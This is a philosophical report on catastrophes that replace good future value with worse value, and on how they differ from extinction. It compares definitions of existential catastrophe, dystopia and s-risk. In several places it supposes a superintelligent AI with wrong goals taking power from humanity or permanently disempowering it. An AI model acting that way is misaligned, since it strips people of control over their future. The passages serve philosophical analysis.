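# Catastrophes that replace good value with worse value, and how they differ from extinction

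## What it means for value to be replaced and not only lost

Much of the philosophy of the long-term future starts from extinction. If humanity dies out early, its descendants will never create or enjoy the good they otherwise would have, and many philosophers hold that this loss is the worst thing about extinction. A catastrophe can also leave people or their successors to live on for millions of years but devote some of their time and resources to things worth less than what would otherwise have existed, or to things worse than nothing. Writers use "existential catastrophe" for an event that eliminates most of the future's value, whether or not it causes extinction, but they have no settled name for the replacement of something good with something worse.

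One future, told in four versions, separates the possibilities. Suppose humanity's descendants are about to settle a hundred star systems.

- The future goes well. All hundred systems fill with people, biological or otherwise, who lead excellent lives for a very long time.
- The future ends early. Before the first ship leaves, everyone dies painlessly, and nothing comes after.
- The future continues with lesser goods. A religious movement gains control of forty systems and covers them with temples. The example comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, where people with sincere but mistaken moral views build "endless temples to their favoured god" instead of promoting the good. Suppose the temples and their worshippers are worth something, though far less than the excellent lives.
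- The future continues with part of it given over to suffering. Whoever controls the forty systems fills them with beings in torment. *Beyond Existential Risk* has a more extreme case, Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain.

The early end is a *pure loss*, because the good that would have existed does not, and nothing good or bad takes its place. The temple future contains an *inferior replacement*, because part of it holds something good, but less good than what would otherwise have been there. The suffering future contains a *bad replacement*, because part of it holds something bad where there would have been something good. These labels are shorthand, not established terms.

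Here, a catastrophe counts as replacing value only if what follows is itself good or bad. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) describes an AI that feels nothing, spreads through space and pursues some worthless goal such as making paperclips. If that AI filled forty star systems with paperclips, the result would still be a pure loss of value, because paperclips, even in bulk, are neither good nor bad.

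A pure loss does not require everyone to die. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) lists several disasters that people survive: a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a tiny population at subsistence level, climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, and a totalitarian regime that keeps most future people in very low-welfare conditions. In Greaves's account, such cases generally involve a massive cut in the size or welfare of the future population. A cut in size is a pure loss, while a cut in welfare is a replacement, because low-welfare lives take the place of good ones. The replacement is inferior if those lives are still worth living and bad if they are not. The nuclear war case involves both loss and replacement, since the survivors are few and live at subsistence level.

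The patterns also differ in how bad they can get. Suppose each well-used system is worth 1 and values add up. The good future is worth 100 and the early end 0. If a temple system is worth a quarter of a good one, the temple future is worth 70. If a system of torment is as bad as a good system is good, the suffering future is worth 20. If the torment spreads from forty systems to sixty, the total falls to −20, which is worse than the early end. A pure loss or an inferior replacement within those hundred systems can't bring the total below 0.

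### The zero point

In all these sums, painless extinction counts as zero, and that choice needs a defence. Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with how much better things would be if humanity or its successors continued than if they ended immediately but painlessly.

Measuring a difference excludes whatever would have happened anyway. Suppose distant aliens, whom humans never meet, live lives worth 500 on the same scale. The universe is then worth 600 if the human future goes well, 570 with the temples and 500 if humanity ends early. The 30 points lost to the temples are 30% of the 100 that depend on humanity, but only 5% of the universe's 600. The measure uses the 30% figure, because the aliens' 500 points would exist with or without humans. It does count what humans do to other creatures, for good or ill, because that depends on whether humans continue.

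A second advantage is that nobody has to know where the true zero of value lies, if there is one. Someone might score the early end at −1,000, the good future at −900 and the temple future at −930. The temple future still loses 30 of the 100 points that separate the good future from the early end. Greaves notes in a footnote that fractions don't require a privileged zero when the quantity being divided is a difference.

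The word "painlessly" matters because dying out can itself be horrific. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The terror and agony of eight billion deaths belong to the process. Assuming a painless extinction excludes them, so a future full of suffering is compared only with the condition of being extinct.

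Forethought uses nearly the same zero point. Its supplement defines value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, with total extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future counts as "near-0" if its value is within 0.001 of zero. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses a similar scale and groups human extinction with permanent disempowerment, since both leave a future of roughly zero value. A scale from 0 to 1 cannot represent futures with negative value. MacAskill treats risks of astronomical suffering as serious, and possibly the top priority, but mostly leaves net-negative futures out of the essay series.

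Zero on this scale is painless extinction, which may not leave the universe empty. Forethought guesses that if nobody from Earth settles our part of the cosmos, the chance that aliens will is perhaps about even. If those aliens would have used the resources well, an AI that gets there first and fills the region with worthless structures has made the universe much worse than painless extinction would have. Its future then has a very negative value, although it contains nothing bad. For some comparisons, Forethought therefore prefers to set zero at a takeover by such an unfeeling, worthless AI. Painless extinction is the more useful zero here because this report compares catastrophes with extinction, but anyone whose classification ignores aliens should say so.

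On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death involved in Going Extinct, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided to have no children. For someone who holds such a view, the value of the future as defined above may be zero, in which case losses can't be meaningfully expressed as a fraction of it. Greaves concedes that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. People who deny that would need another benchmark, though Greaves expects that they would still count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

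### What counts as extinction

Greaves adds the word "premature" to the obvious definition of extinction, the end of the human species. The qualifier is needed because humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the heat death of the universe will eventually leave no usable energy. If humanity lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe.

The survival of *Homo sapiens* is also the wrong measure of whether value is lost. Greaves gives two reasons why losing humans would be worse than losing most other animals: humans have a greater capacity for well-being, and their intelligence produced the technologies that have raised populations and living standards and might one day take people beyond Earth. Both traits would remain if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a distinct species. They would also remain if enhanced "posthumans", artificial intelligence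 or a mutated competitor species took over, provided that the newcomers were intelligent and sentient (able to feel).

The definition of extinction does not depend on location, for a similar reason. If Earth became uninhabitable while settlements elsewhere thrived, this might not be terrible for the future as a whole. But the existence of unrelated aliens would not make up for the loss of life from Earth. Greaves settles on the definition "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Because this is a different event from the end of the human species, this report calls the first "extinction" and the second "human extinction".

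The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres points out that a superintelligent AI that killed everyone would fit that description, so by that definition humanity would have survived its own destruction. Greaves's wording requires sentience, so an AI that feels nothing would not continue the line. Even then, the outcome need not be a catastrophe. Greaves notes that an unfeeling AI might create large numbers of other beings with high welfare, and what matters from an impartial point of view is that such beings exist throughout the long future.

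Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, disagrees. Her definition of humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so in a world of thriving uploads (human minds copied onto computers), humanity has ended. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us, and argues that humans care who does the science and enjoys the music, though it may not matter from the cosmic point of view. On her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. Greaves's definition suits an impartial measure of value better, but Finneron-Burns's objection still has a place as a claim about how much a future without humans could be worth.

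### Replacing people and replacing value

Human extinction and the loss of value can each occur without the other. In Greaves's successor species example, humans are gone, but beings just as intelligent and sentient live on in their place. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the reverse case, in which a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes power from humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but chooses to conserve *Homo sapiens*, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

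| | Most of the value survives | Most of the value is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Humans and their descendants flourish | *Beyond Existential Risk*: humans kept like pandas in a future of near-zero value |
| Humans do not survive | Greaves: a successor species, equally sentient and intelligent, flourishes | Nothing follows, or successors follow who lack what mattered |

The panda case shows that human extinction is not necessary for an existential catastrophe, and the successor species case shows that it is not sufficient. The first result also holds under Greaves's broader definition of extinction, because the conserved humans are still intelligent, sentient and from Earth. The second needs rewording, because no extinction in the broad sense has taken place if a worthy successor arrives. Anyone who agrees with Finneron-Burns would move the successor species into the right-hand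 column, and the disagreement would then be about value rather than the meaning of a word.

Her examples in the top right cell are varied. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but can't rebuild the population, and nearly all of the loss is pure. In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. If the survivors are contented, their lives are an inferior replacement for lives that would have included art, science and complex language, at least for people who value those things in themselves. In Hell on Earth, there is no extinction, but every human leads a wretched life, which is bad replacement.

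Extinction and replacement can coincide in the bottom right cell. Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the species dies out permanently, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, and normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack some attribute or capacity that matters. Final extinction is a pure loss if no one else takes humanity's place. Normative extinction could be any of the three patterns, depending on what the successors do. If a non-sentient AI outlived humanity and filled the galaxy with mildly contented creatures that were not very intelligent, no life from Earth would be both intelligent and sentient. Extinction in Greaves's sense would then have occurred along with an inferior replacement. If the creatures were miserable, the replacement would be bad.

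The table has only two columns, but real futures could fall anywhere between them. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may divide the resources of space, with some putting their share to the best use and others using theirs for something less valuable or to produce bads. The forty temple systems are an example. They reduce the value of the future by 30%, an enormous loss that may still be too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

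To classify a future like that, a person has to answer these questions, and it helps to take them in order:

1. Which definition of catastrophe applies? Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, define the existential kind by the loss of humanity's potential, and other definitions look at the loss of value directly.
2. What would have happened otherwise, and how much worse is this? The size of the loss depends on the share of the future replaced and on the value of the replacement relative to the original, which a short formula combines.
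3. Has the change already happened, and will it last?
4. Which theory of value supplies the verdict, and would a rival theory reverse it?
5. How does the outcome compare with extinction?

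## Which existing definitions cover it

Bostrom, Ord and others have defined several kinds of catastrophe that people or their successors could survive. Some definitions depend on how much of humanity's potential has been lost, others on how much suffering there is, and a recent one on whether humans still have any influence. Two futures from the hundred star systems are good test cases for these definitions: the temple future, worth 70 out of 100, and the future with forty systems in torment, worth 20.

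### Definitions based on potential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom graded risks by how many people they affect and by whether the harm is endurable or terminal. People can recover from endurable harm, or at least find ways to cope with it. Terminal harm either kills them or permanently takes away most of their potential to live the sort of life they want. It therefore includes things that people live through, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential catastrophe, which happens when an existential risk comes true, is terminal harm to all of humanity, so the 2002 definition already covered catastrophes with survivors.

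Bostrom sorted these catastrophes into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. The other two classes, *shrieks* and *whimpers*, include cases where worse value replaces good value.

In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". One of Bostrom's examples is close to the temple future: an intolerant world government, perhaps acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, decides to realise only a very small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. In another, a single uploaded mind becomes vastly more intelligent than everyone else and remakes the world to suit its selfish preferences. Bostrom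 adds in brackets that in the worst case this world would be "worse than worthless". Shrieks therefore include both inferior and bad replacement, and he separates the two only in that remark.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. Bostrom describes how this could result from competition among digital minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some of them, the "hobbyists", spend part of their resources on unproductive things they enjoy. Others multiply faster because they spend everything on whatever is most productive. If nobody enforces property rights, the hobbyists eventually die out. If property rights hold almost perfectly, even across cosmic distances, the hobbyists keep what they own, but it becomes a shrinking share of all resources. Bostrom thinks this milder outcome may or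 may not be a whimper, depending on how much potential is lost.

A whimper may or may not replace the value it destroys, depending on what the winners are like. Bostrom warns that the activities that win out may not involve any consciousness, in which case nothing of value replaces what was lost. If the winners lead dull but worthwhile lives, the hobbyists' lives are replaced by less good ones, and if the winners are miserable, by bad ones. Bostrom doesn't draw these distinctions, because whether something counts as a whimper depends only on how much of what we value is left.

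A future must lose a great deal of its value to count as a shriek or a whimper. The temple future keeps 70% of its value, which is not a narrow band. If temples covered all hundred systems and each system were worth a hundredth of a good one, the total would be 1 out of a possible 100, and the future would clearly be a shriek. The torment future, with a total of 20, is harder to classify.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changes the second half of the definition to "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". It also introduces four new classes that depend on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

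- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

As before, "humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life.

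Stagnation depends only on technology, so if a stable world regime blocked further progress at a level slightly above today's, humanity would have stagnated even if everyone was content. Most of the loss would be pure, because the hundred star systems would stay empty. The lives on Earth might also be an inferior replacement for those that mature technology would have allowed, but the definition doesn't require this.

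Flawed realization does require a judgement of value. A flaw is irremediable if nobody could feasibly correct it later, and dismal if it leaves only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised. Bostrom's main subclass, *unconsummated realization*, is a civilisation that has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Some of his examples are pure losses, such as machines without consciousness replacing biological minds, or a world with far less consciousness than its resources could support. Others are inferior replacements, such as a vast number of minds that are much less happy than they could have been, or a world of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient of the best futures.

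Some flawed realizations contain things that are bad in themselves. Bostrom expects general agreement that a future is dismally flawed if a small population leads "a miserable existence" in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. He also suggests in a footnote that if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilisation that leaves them to suffer could count as a flawed realization. He counts that suffering as a failure to help, not as something that could make the future's total value negative.

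The remaining categories concern decline. In *ephemeral realization*, the other subclass of flawed realization, a mature civilisation starts well but is set up in a way that dooms it to degenerate. Bostrom's examples include a race to colonise space in which competitors burn up cosmic resources just to stay ahead. In *subsequent ruination*, the set-up is sound but the civilisation is later ruined, most likely after encountering a hostile outside intelligence. Neither category specifies what follows the decline. Invaders might empty the hundred systems, which would be a pure loss, or enslave everyone, which would probably be a bad replacement.

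Since "dismally" means that only a small part of the value remains, the test does not separate positive totals from negative ones. Totals of 1 and −20 both count as flawed realizations, although painless extinction, at 0, is worse than the first and better than the second. Bostrom notes that on some theories of value there are conditions much worse than death, and that his scale of severity could extend to "hellish", but he says he will not explore the possibility. He also allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial because it prevents a worse one. His framework can therefore include catastrophes worse than extinction, but it does not put them in a separate class.

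The two papers also differ on extinction that prevents a bad future. In 2002, Bostrom treated "it is not worse to be alive" as an implicit assumption in the definition of a bang, so if it were better not to exist, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster. Under the 2013 definition, every premature extinction is an existential catastrophe, including any that are benign on some theories of value. Suppose the only alternative to extinction was a future with sixty systems in torment, worth −20. Extinction would then improve matters by 20 points and still be an existential catastrophe. The 2013 paper explicitly doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad overall, so the label alone doesn't show that preventing the event would make the future better.

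### Dystopias

Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe is shorter: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Michael Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, published by Convergence Analysis, compares it with Bostrom's wording and quotes Ord's remarks on how complete the destruction has to be. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but adds that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The torment future clearly meets the first condition, since 80 of the 100 points are gone, but not everyone would call the remaining 20 "very little".

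Aird would prefer to say that "the vast majority" of the potential is gone. He classes smaller permanent losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", and points out that these can still be important. The temple future would be one of them.

Ord's definition can apply even when nothing gets worse. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now, an event that merely locks in the present state of civilisation is an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the long-term result may be disastrous. Inferior replacement often looks like this, because people may never see the better lives that theirs have displaced.

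Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes by what survives. Humans may be gone, civilisation may be gone, or civilisation may remain in an *unrecoverable dystopia*, which he describes as "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". This description is ambiguous about how bad such a future would be, because "terrible" suggests a future worse than nothing, while "little or no value" suggests one at or slightly above zero.

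He then sorts dystopias into three kinds by how many of their inhabitants want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, illustrates each kind.

- Nobody wants an *undesired dystopia*. In a toy example from the writer Scott Alexander, everyone has to spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks the rules. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill them if they stopped.
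- Some people want an *enforced dystopia* and impose it on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional case.
- Most people want a *desired dystopia*.

This division helps explain how a dystopia could arise and last, but it doesn't separate inferior replacements from bad ones. Whether Alexander's society is better or worse than nothing depends on what the other sixteen hours are like. Desired dystopias are even more mixed. Ord's examples, which Aird quotes, include worlds where people lock in a single fundamentalist religion, never recognise some key form of harm or injustice, or deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel. The religious world could be an inferior replacement, like the temples, and the world with the unrecognised harm could be a bad one if the victims' lives are bad enough. The unfeeling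 machines literally replace humanity, but they are a pure loss if nothing of value exists alongside them.

In everyday speech, a dystopia is a place where life is horrible. Contributors to the EA Forum define it more broadly, as a civilisation "devoid of most value". They note that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, might have to apply the word to a world in which everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Such a world would be far better than painless extinction, while Orwell's might be far worse, so calling a future a dystopia doesn't establish whether it is better or worse than extinction.

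### Definitions based on suffering

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) fills in the hellish end of Bostrom's severity scale, which he had left empty. It first cites a study in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed rated some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that these judgements were mostly about conditions the patients had imagined rather than experienced. The study also covers individual patients, not civilisations. But it only needs to make the idea of a fate worse than death plausible, because if individuals can have such fates, so can a population made up of them.

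A suffering risk, or *s-risk*, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has occurred in Earth's history. An outcome qualifies because of how much suffering it contains, regardless of how much potential is lost or how much happiness exists elsewhere.

Forty star systems in torment would easily qualify as an s-risk. The temple future would not, even if the temples spread to all hundred systems and were worth almost nothing, because nobody in it suffers severely. The concept therefore covers bad replacement on a large enough scale, but not inferior replacement at any scale.

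Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome, which can overlap. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, at some point, a large enough fraction of the population is in hellish conditions that their suffering overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, at some point, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber those whose lives are mostly happy. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live.

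If every star system has the same population, forty systems in torment and sixty flourishing would be an astronomical suffering outcome but not a net suffering outcome. Sixty in torment would also be a net suffering outcome, and a pan-generational one if the imbalance lasted for the whole of history. Counting people matches the report's scale only because a tormented system on that scale is exactly as bad as a flourishing one is good. If each tormented system were five times as bad, the total with forty of them would be 60 − 200 = −140, even though happy people would still outnumber unhappy ones. Sotala and Gloor present their count as a simplified calculus, and anyone who thinks torment can be more intense than happiness would need to add up value instead of people.

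The amount of suffering in Earth's past is also easy to exceed. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in ten billion of them were in torment, 10¹⁵ minds would be suffering, more than a hundred thousand times today's human population. Almost any very large future could therefore contain an astronomical amount of suffering, however well it went on the whole. Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, originally used a similar definition. A revised version still considers only suffering, but it describes s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering we should expect in the future instead of the suffering in Earth's past.

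The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* uses a narrower term for a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also "creates negative value on an astronomical scale". Some writers call this *hyperexistential*. The temple future doesn't qualify, since it creates nothing bad. A future with sixty systems in torment clearly does. With forty in torment, they contribute −40 but the flourishing systems keep the total at 20, and the definition leaves unclear whether the negative value has to outweigh the positive. It would be clearer to reserve "hellish" for futures whose total is below zero, since those are the ones worse than painless extinction.

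### Why some s-risks are not existential risks

In his talk, Daniel calls s-risks the worst existential risks, but he qualifies the claim. He imagines a universe where one quarter is filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this as humanity fulfilling its potential. On that view, there would be suffering on an astronomical scale without an existential catastrophe.

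This can happen, for example, when the suffering takes up too small a share of the future to remove most of its value. Each system that goes from flourishing to torment lowers the total by 2 points, one for the good that is lost and one for the bad that replaces it. Ten such systems lower the total from 100 to 80, so most of the value remains despite a vast amount of suffering. The Foundational Research Institute's example of a quarter in torment would give a total of 50, which is exactly on the boundary for losing most of the value. The result also depends on how much weight suffering gets. If a tormented system is three times as bad as a good one is good, a quarter in torment cancels out everything else, and the total is zero.

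Alternatively, the suffering may be part of the best future that anyone could have achieved. If the flourishing systems couldn't exist without some suffering, that suffering wouldn't curtail humanity's potential or replace anything better. Torment also replaces nothing good if it appears in systems that would otherwise have stayed empty and leaves the hundred good ones unaffected, although it makes the future worse. So s-risks include the worst bad replacements, but not every s-risk is a replacement.

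The talk gives a more realistic example of how such suffering could coexist with success. The first sentient artificial minds might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language. People could create them in very large numbers and cause them to suffer without noticing. If the civilisation's other members flourished, its history might still realise most of its value despite containing an astronomical amount of suffering.

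Aird has drawn Venn diagrams in which suffering, existential and global catastrophes overlap only in part. They overlap only partly because each category is defined by a different criterion. A global catastrophe, in the loose sense he adopts, does serious damage to human well-being around the world, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be enough. A desired dystopia could begin without any such damage, while a pandemic could kill 10 million people and leave the long-term future much the same.

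### Loss of influence without loss of value

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish *permanent human disempowerment* from human extinction and irreversible civilizational collapse. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it loses all meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and has no realistic way to regain it. They say this could happen despite "continued biological survival and material prosperity", perhaps gradually, as people delegate more decisions to AI systems.

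MacAskill expects disempowerment to leave a future of roughly zero value, but the definition from Sienicki and Sienicki doesn't imply this. If humans lost all influence to an AI that filled the hundred systems with excellent lives, the future might still be worth 100, at least to those who don't value human self-rule for its own sake. If human believers built the temples, the value would fall to 70 without any disempowerment. Loss of influence could cause a replacement, but it isn't evidence of how good the replacement will be.

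### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What decides whether an outcome counts | Inferior replacement | Bad replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's shriek | Posthumanity realises only a very narrow band of what is desirable | Yes, if extreme | Yes, but only mentioned in passing |
| Bostrom's whimper | What we value gradually disappears or nearly disappears | Yes, if extreme | Yes, if extreme, but not singled out |
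| Bostrom's permanent stagnation | Humanity never reaches technological maturity | Only incidentally | Only incidentally |
| Bostrom's flawed realization | Only a small part of the value is attainable, and nobody can fix this | Yes, if extreme | Yes, if the loss is extreme, but not separated from inferior |
| Bostrom's subsequent ruination | Good prospects are permanently ruined | Yes, if extreme | Yes, if the loss is extreme, but not separated from inferior |
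| Ord's unrecoverable dystopia | Civilisation survives with little or no value | Yes, if extreme | Yes, but not separated from inferior |
| Sotala and Gloor's s-risk | Severe suffering vastly exceeds all of Earth's so far | No | Yes, if the scale is astronomical |
| EA Forum's hellish existential catastrophe | Potential is gone and there is astronomical negative value | No | Yes, if both conditions hold |
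| Sienicki and Sienicki's permanent disempowerment | Humans permanently lose influence over the future | Only incidentally | Only incidentally |

Two of these terms refer specifically to bad outcomes, but none refers specifically to inferior ones. A modest inferior replacement can therefore lack a name even when it does more damage than a bad one. For example, ten systems in torment are a loss of 20 points and count as an s-risk, while forty systems of temples are a loss of 30 points but fit none of the terms in the table. Aird's "non-existential trajectory changes" would include the temples, but also many permanent losses that involve no replacement, such as a somewhat smaller population.

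Torres's normative extinction, in which humanity's successors lack something that matters, comes closer to covering replacement. But it concerns who takes humanity's place, so it may not cover the temple builders, who could be ordinary humans.

### Whether low-value futures should count as existential catastrophes

Not everyone thinks "existential catastrophe" should be defined this broadly. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (2022), the forum writer Arepo argues that the term conflates how long and how widely civilisation lasts with how good life in it is. Under the usual definitions, a civilisation could fill the galaxy, survive until the end of the universe and still count as an existential catastrophe because its people were less well off than they might have been. Arepo finds this odd for a word about existence. The usual definitions also raise the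 question of how much welfare has to be missing. He would ask about the quantity and the quality of future life separately.

He also objects that an existential catastrophe might happen without anyone alive recognising it. Suppose everyone came to accept a moral theory on which creating more happy people isn't important, and so people lived happily on Earth until the Sun died and never spread to other stars. The standard definitions would count this as an existential catastrophe. Arepo himself thinks that larger happy populations are better, but he considers it biasing to build that view into the vocabulary.

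Arepo argues that the usual examples of dystopia are mostly cases of delayed extinction. Ord writes that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity would then be more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover. If a regime keeps everyone on Earth until they die out, the hundred star systems stay empty, and nearly all of the loss is pure, however good or bad life was under the regime. Arepo concedes that this argument doesn't work for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its heat death, because the loss in that case lies in how people live.

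He thinks s-risks have a similar problem, because what counts as one depends on the moral theory. On a sufficiently negative view, a universe of happy people who occasionally feel a little sad about their ancestors would be a suffering catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of Aird's wording, which refers only to suffering on an astronomical scale. It applies less to Sotala and Gloor's definition, which requires the suffering to be severe.

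Bostrom defends the broad definition on the grounds that the other classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. The future could be so long that small, persistent inefficiencies add up to an enormous loss. If temples worth a hundredth of a good system covered all hundred systems, 99 of the 100 points would be lost, compared with all 100 in painless extinction. A definition limited to extinction would leave out this loss of 99, as well as the loss of 120 from sixty systems in torment.

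That is a strong reason to care about low-value futures as much as extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about mixing quantity with quality. The hundred poor temple systems are worth 1 in total, and so is a future in which people settle one system, lead excellent lives there and leave the other ninety-nine empty. People could improve the first future by adopting better values and the second by settling more systems. It is reasonable to call both existential catastrophes, as long as it is also clear that the first is an inferior replacement and the second a pure loss. Giving the replacement pattern its own name answers Arepo's objection better than narrowing the category would.

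His question about how much welfare must be missing is harder to answer with the definitions above, because "drastically", "dismally" and "very little" all leave room for disagreement about whether a future worth 20 out of 100 counts. Greaves defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost value, so people can at least argue about what fraction must be lost.

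## Choosing a comparison and measuring the loss

Whether a future counts as a loss depends on what it is compared with. In the examples so far, a hundred star systems full of excellent lives was both the best possible future and the one that would have come about without the catastrophe. Usually these two differ. The future people expect may be well short of the best possible one and still far better than the present.

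### One takeover, three verdicts

Suppose the temple builders gain permanent control of all hundred systems instead of forty. Each temple system is still worth a quarter of an excellent one, so the total is 25. Before the takeover, humanity had a 20% chance of dying out early and an 80% chance of surviving to create a future worth 50 on average. The expected value of the future, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, was 0.8 × 50 = 40. The best attainable future was worth 100. If people had kept living on Earth as they do today for as long as the planet allowed, the total would have been 1.

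| Compared with | Value of that future | Effect of the takeover | Verdict, if an existential catastrophe must cost more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best attainable future | 100 | Loss of 75 (75%) | An existential catastrophe |
| The future people expected | 40 | Loss of 15 (37.5%) | A serious loss, but not an existential catastrophe |
| The present state continued | 1 | Gain of 24 | An improvement |

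The temples are the same in every row. Three people could agree on all the facts and the value of every outcome and still disagree about whether the takeover was a catastrophe.

Comparing with the present is closest to how people ordinarily think about harm. In *Catastrophic Risk*, for instance, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson defines a risk as a probability of an outcome that the decision-maker considers worse than the status quo. This comparison doesn't require a forecast or any idea of the best future. But it leaves out almost everything that makes extinction so bad. An early end would count as a loss of only 1 point, although people had expected a future worth 40. Permanently locking in today's civilisation would count as no loss, though Ord would call it an existential catastrophe.

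Comparing with the best attainable future has the opposite problem, because it counts too many outcomes as catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, note that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to bring about something extremely good is itself a catastrophe. Their example is a planet where life could have arisen but didn't. They find it odd to call this an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years, and would rather say that the planet missed an *existential eucatastrophe*, their term for an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before.

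By the same comparison, futures that almost anyone would welcome can count as large losses. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a Common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, with hardly any suffering among people or animals. If the best attainable future were a hundred times better, this utopia would fall 99% short of it. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of such futures as barren or hollow, since their joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good achieved so far. A respondent in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* had trouble with the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" because it could describe either destruction or a future far better than the present that might have been better still. *Democratising Risk*, which criticises what it sees as a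 techno-utopian approach to the subject, lists among that approach's main claims that failing to realise humanity's full potential value is an existential catastrophe.

One could also measure the loss by how much worse the best future still within reach has become, instead of comparing the outcome with the best future. This is one way to understand "loss of potential", and Greaves rejects it for two reasons. First, almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. Second, and more practically, the measure can miss a large loss. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Suppose life under the dictatorship has a total value of 0, and overthrowing it would lead to the full 100. The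 best future still within reach is worth 100, just as before, so this measure shows no loss, even though the expected value has fallen from 100 to about 1.

Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity always followed the best possible course of action. This assumption rules out many of the catastrophes that worry people, including permanent dictatorships, which are catastrophes precisely because people would not be following that course.

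The remaining option is to compare the outcome with the expected future, as Greaves does and as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. This comparison counts the fall from 100 to 1 as a loss, and it doesn't treat every missed opportunity as a disaster. Its weakness is that the result depends on how pessimistic people were beforehand. For illustration, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8. Compared with that forecast, a takeover that fills all hundred systems with temples is a gain of 17 points, from 8 to 25.

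If the forecast is right, this verdict is right too, so it isn't a reason to reject the comparison. The builders would have replaced a very poor prospect with a less poor one. The result is still 75 points below the best attainable value, and people who care about that shortfall can report it separately, as long as they don't call it a loss that the builders caused. Because a verdict depends on the forecast behind it, the two should be reported together. The question of which probabilities the forecast should use belongs with judging when a catastrophe has happened.

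### Greaves's inequality

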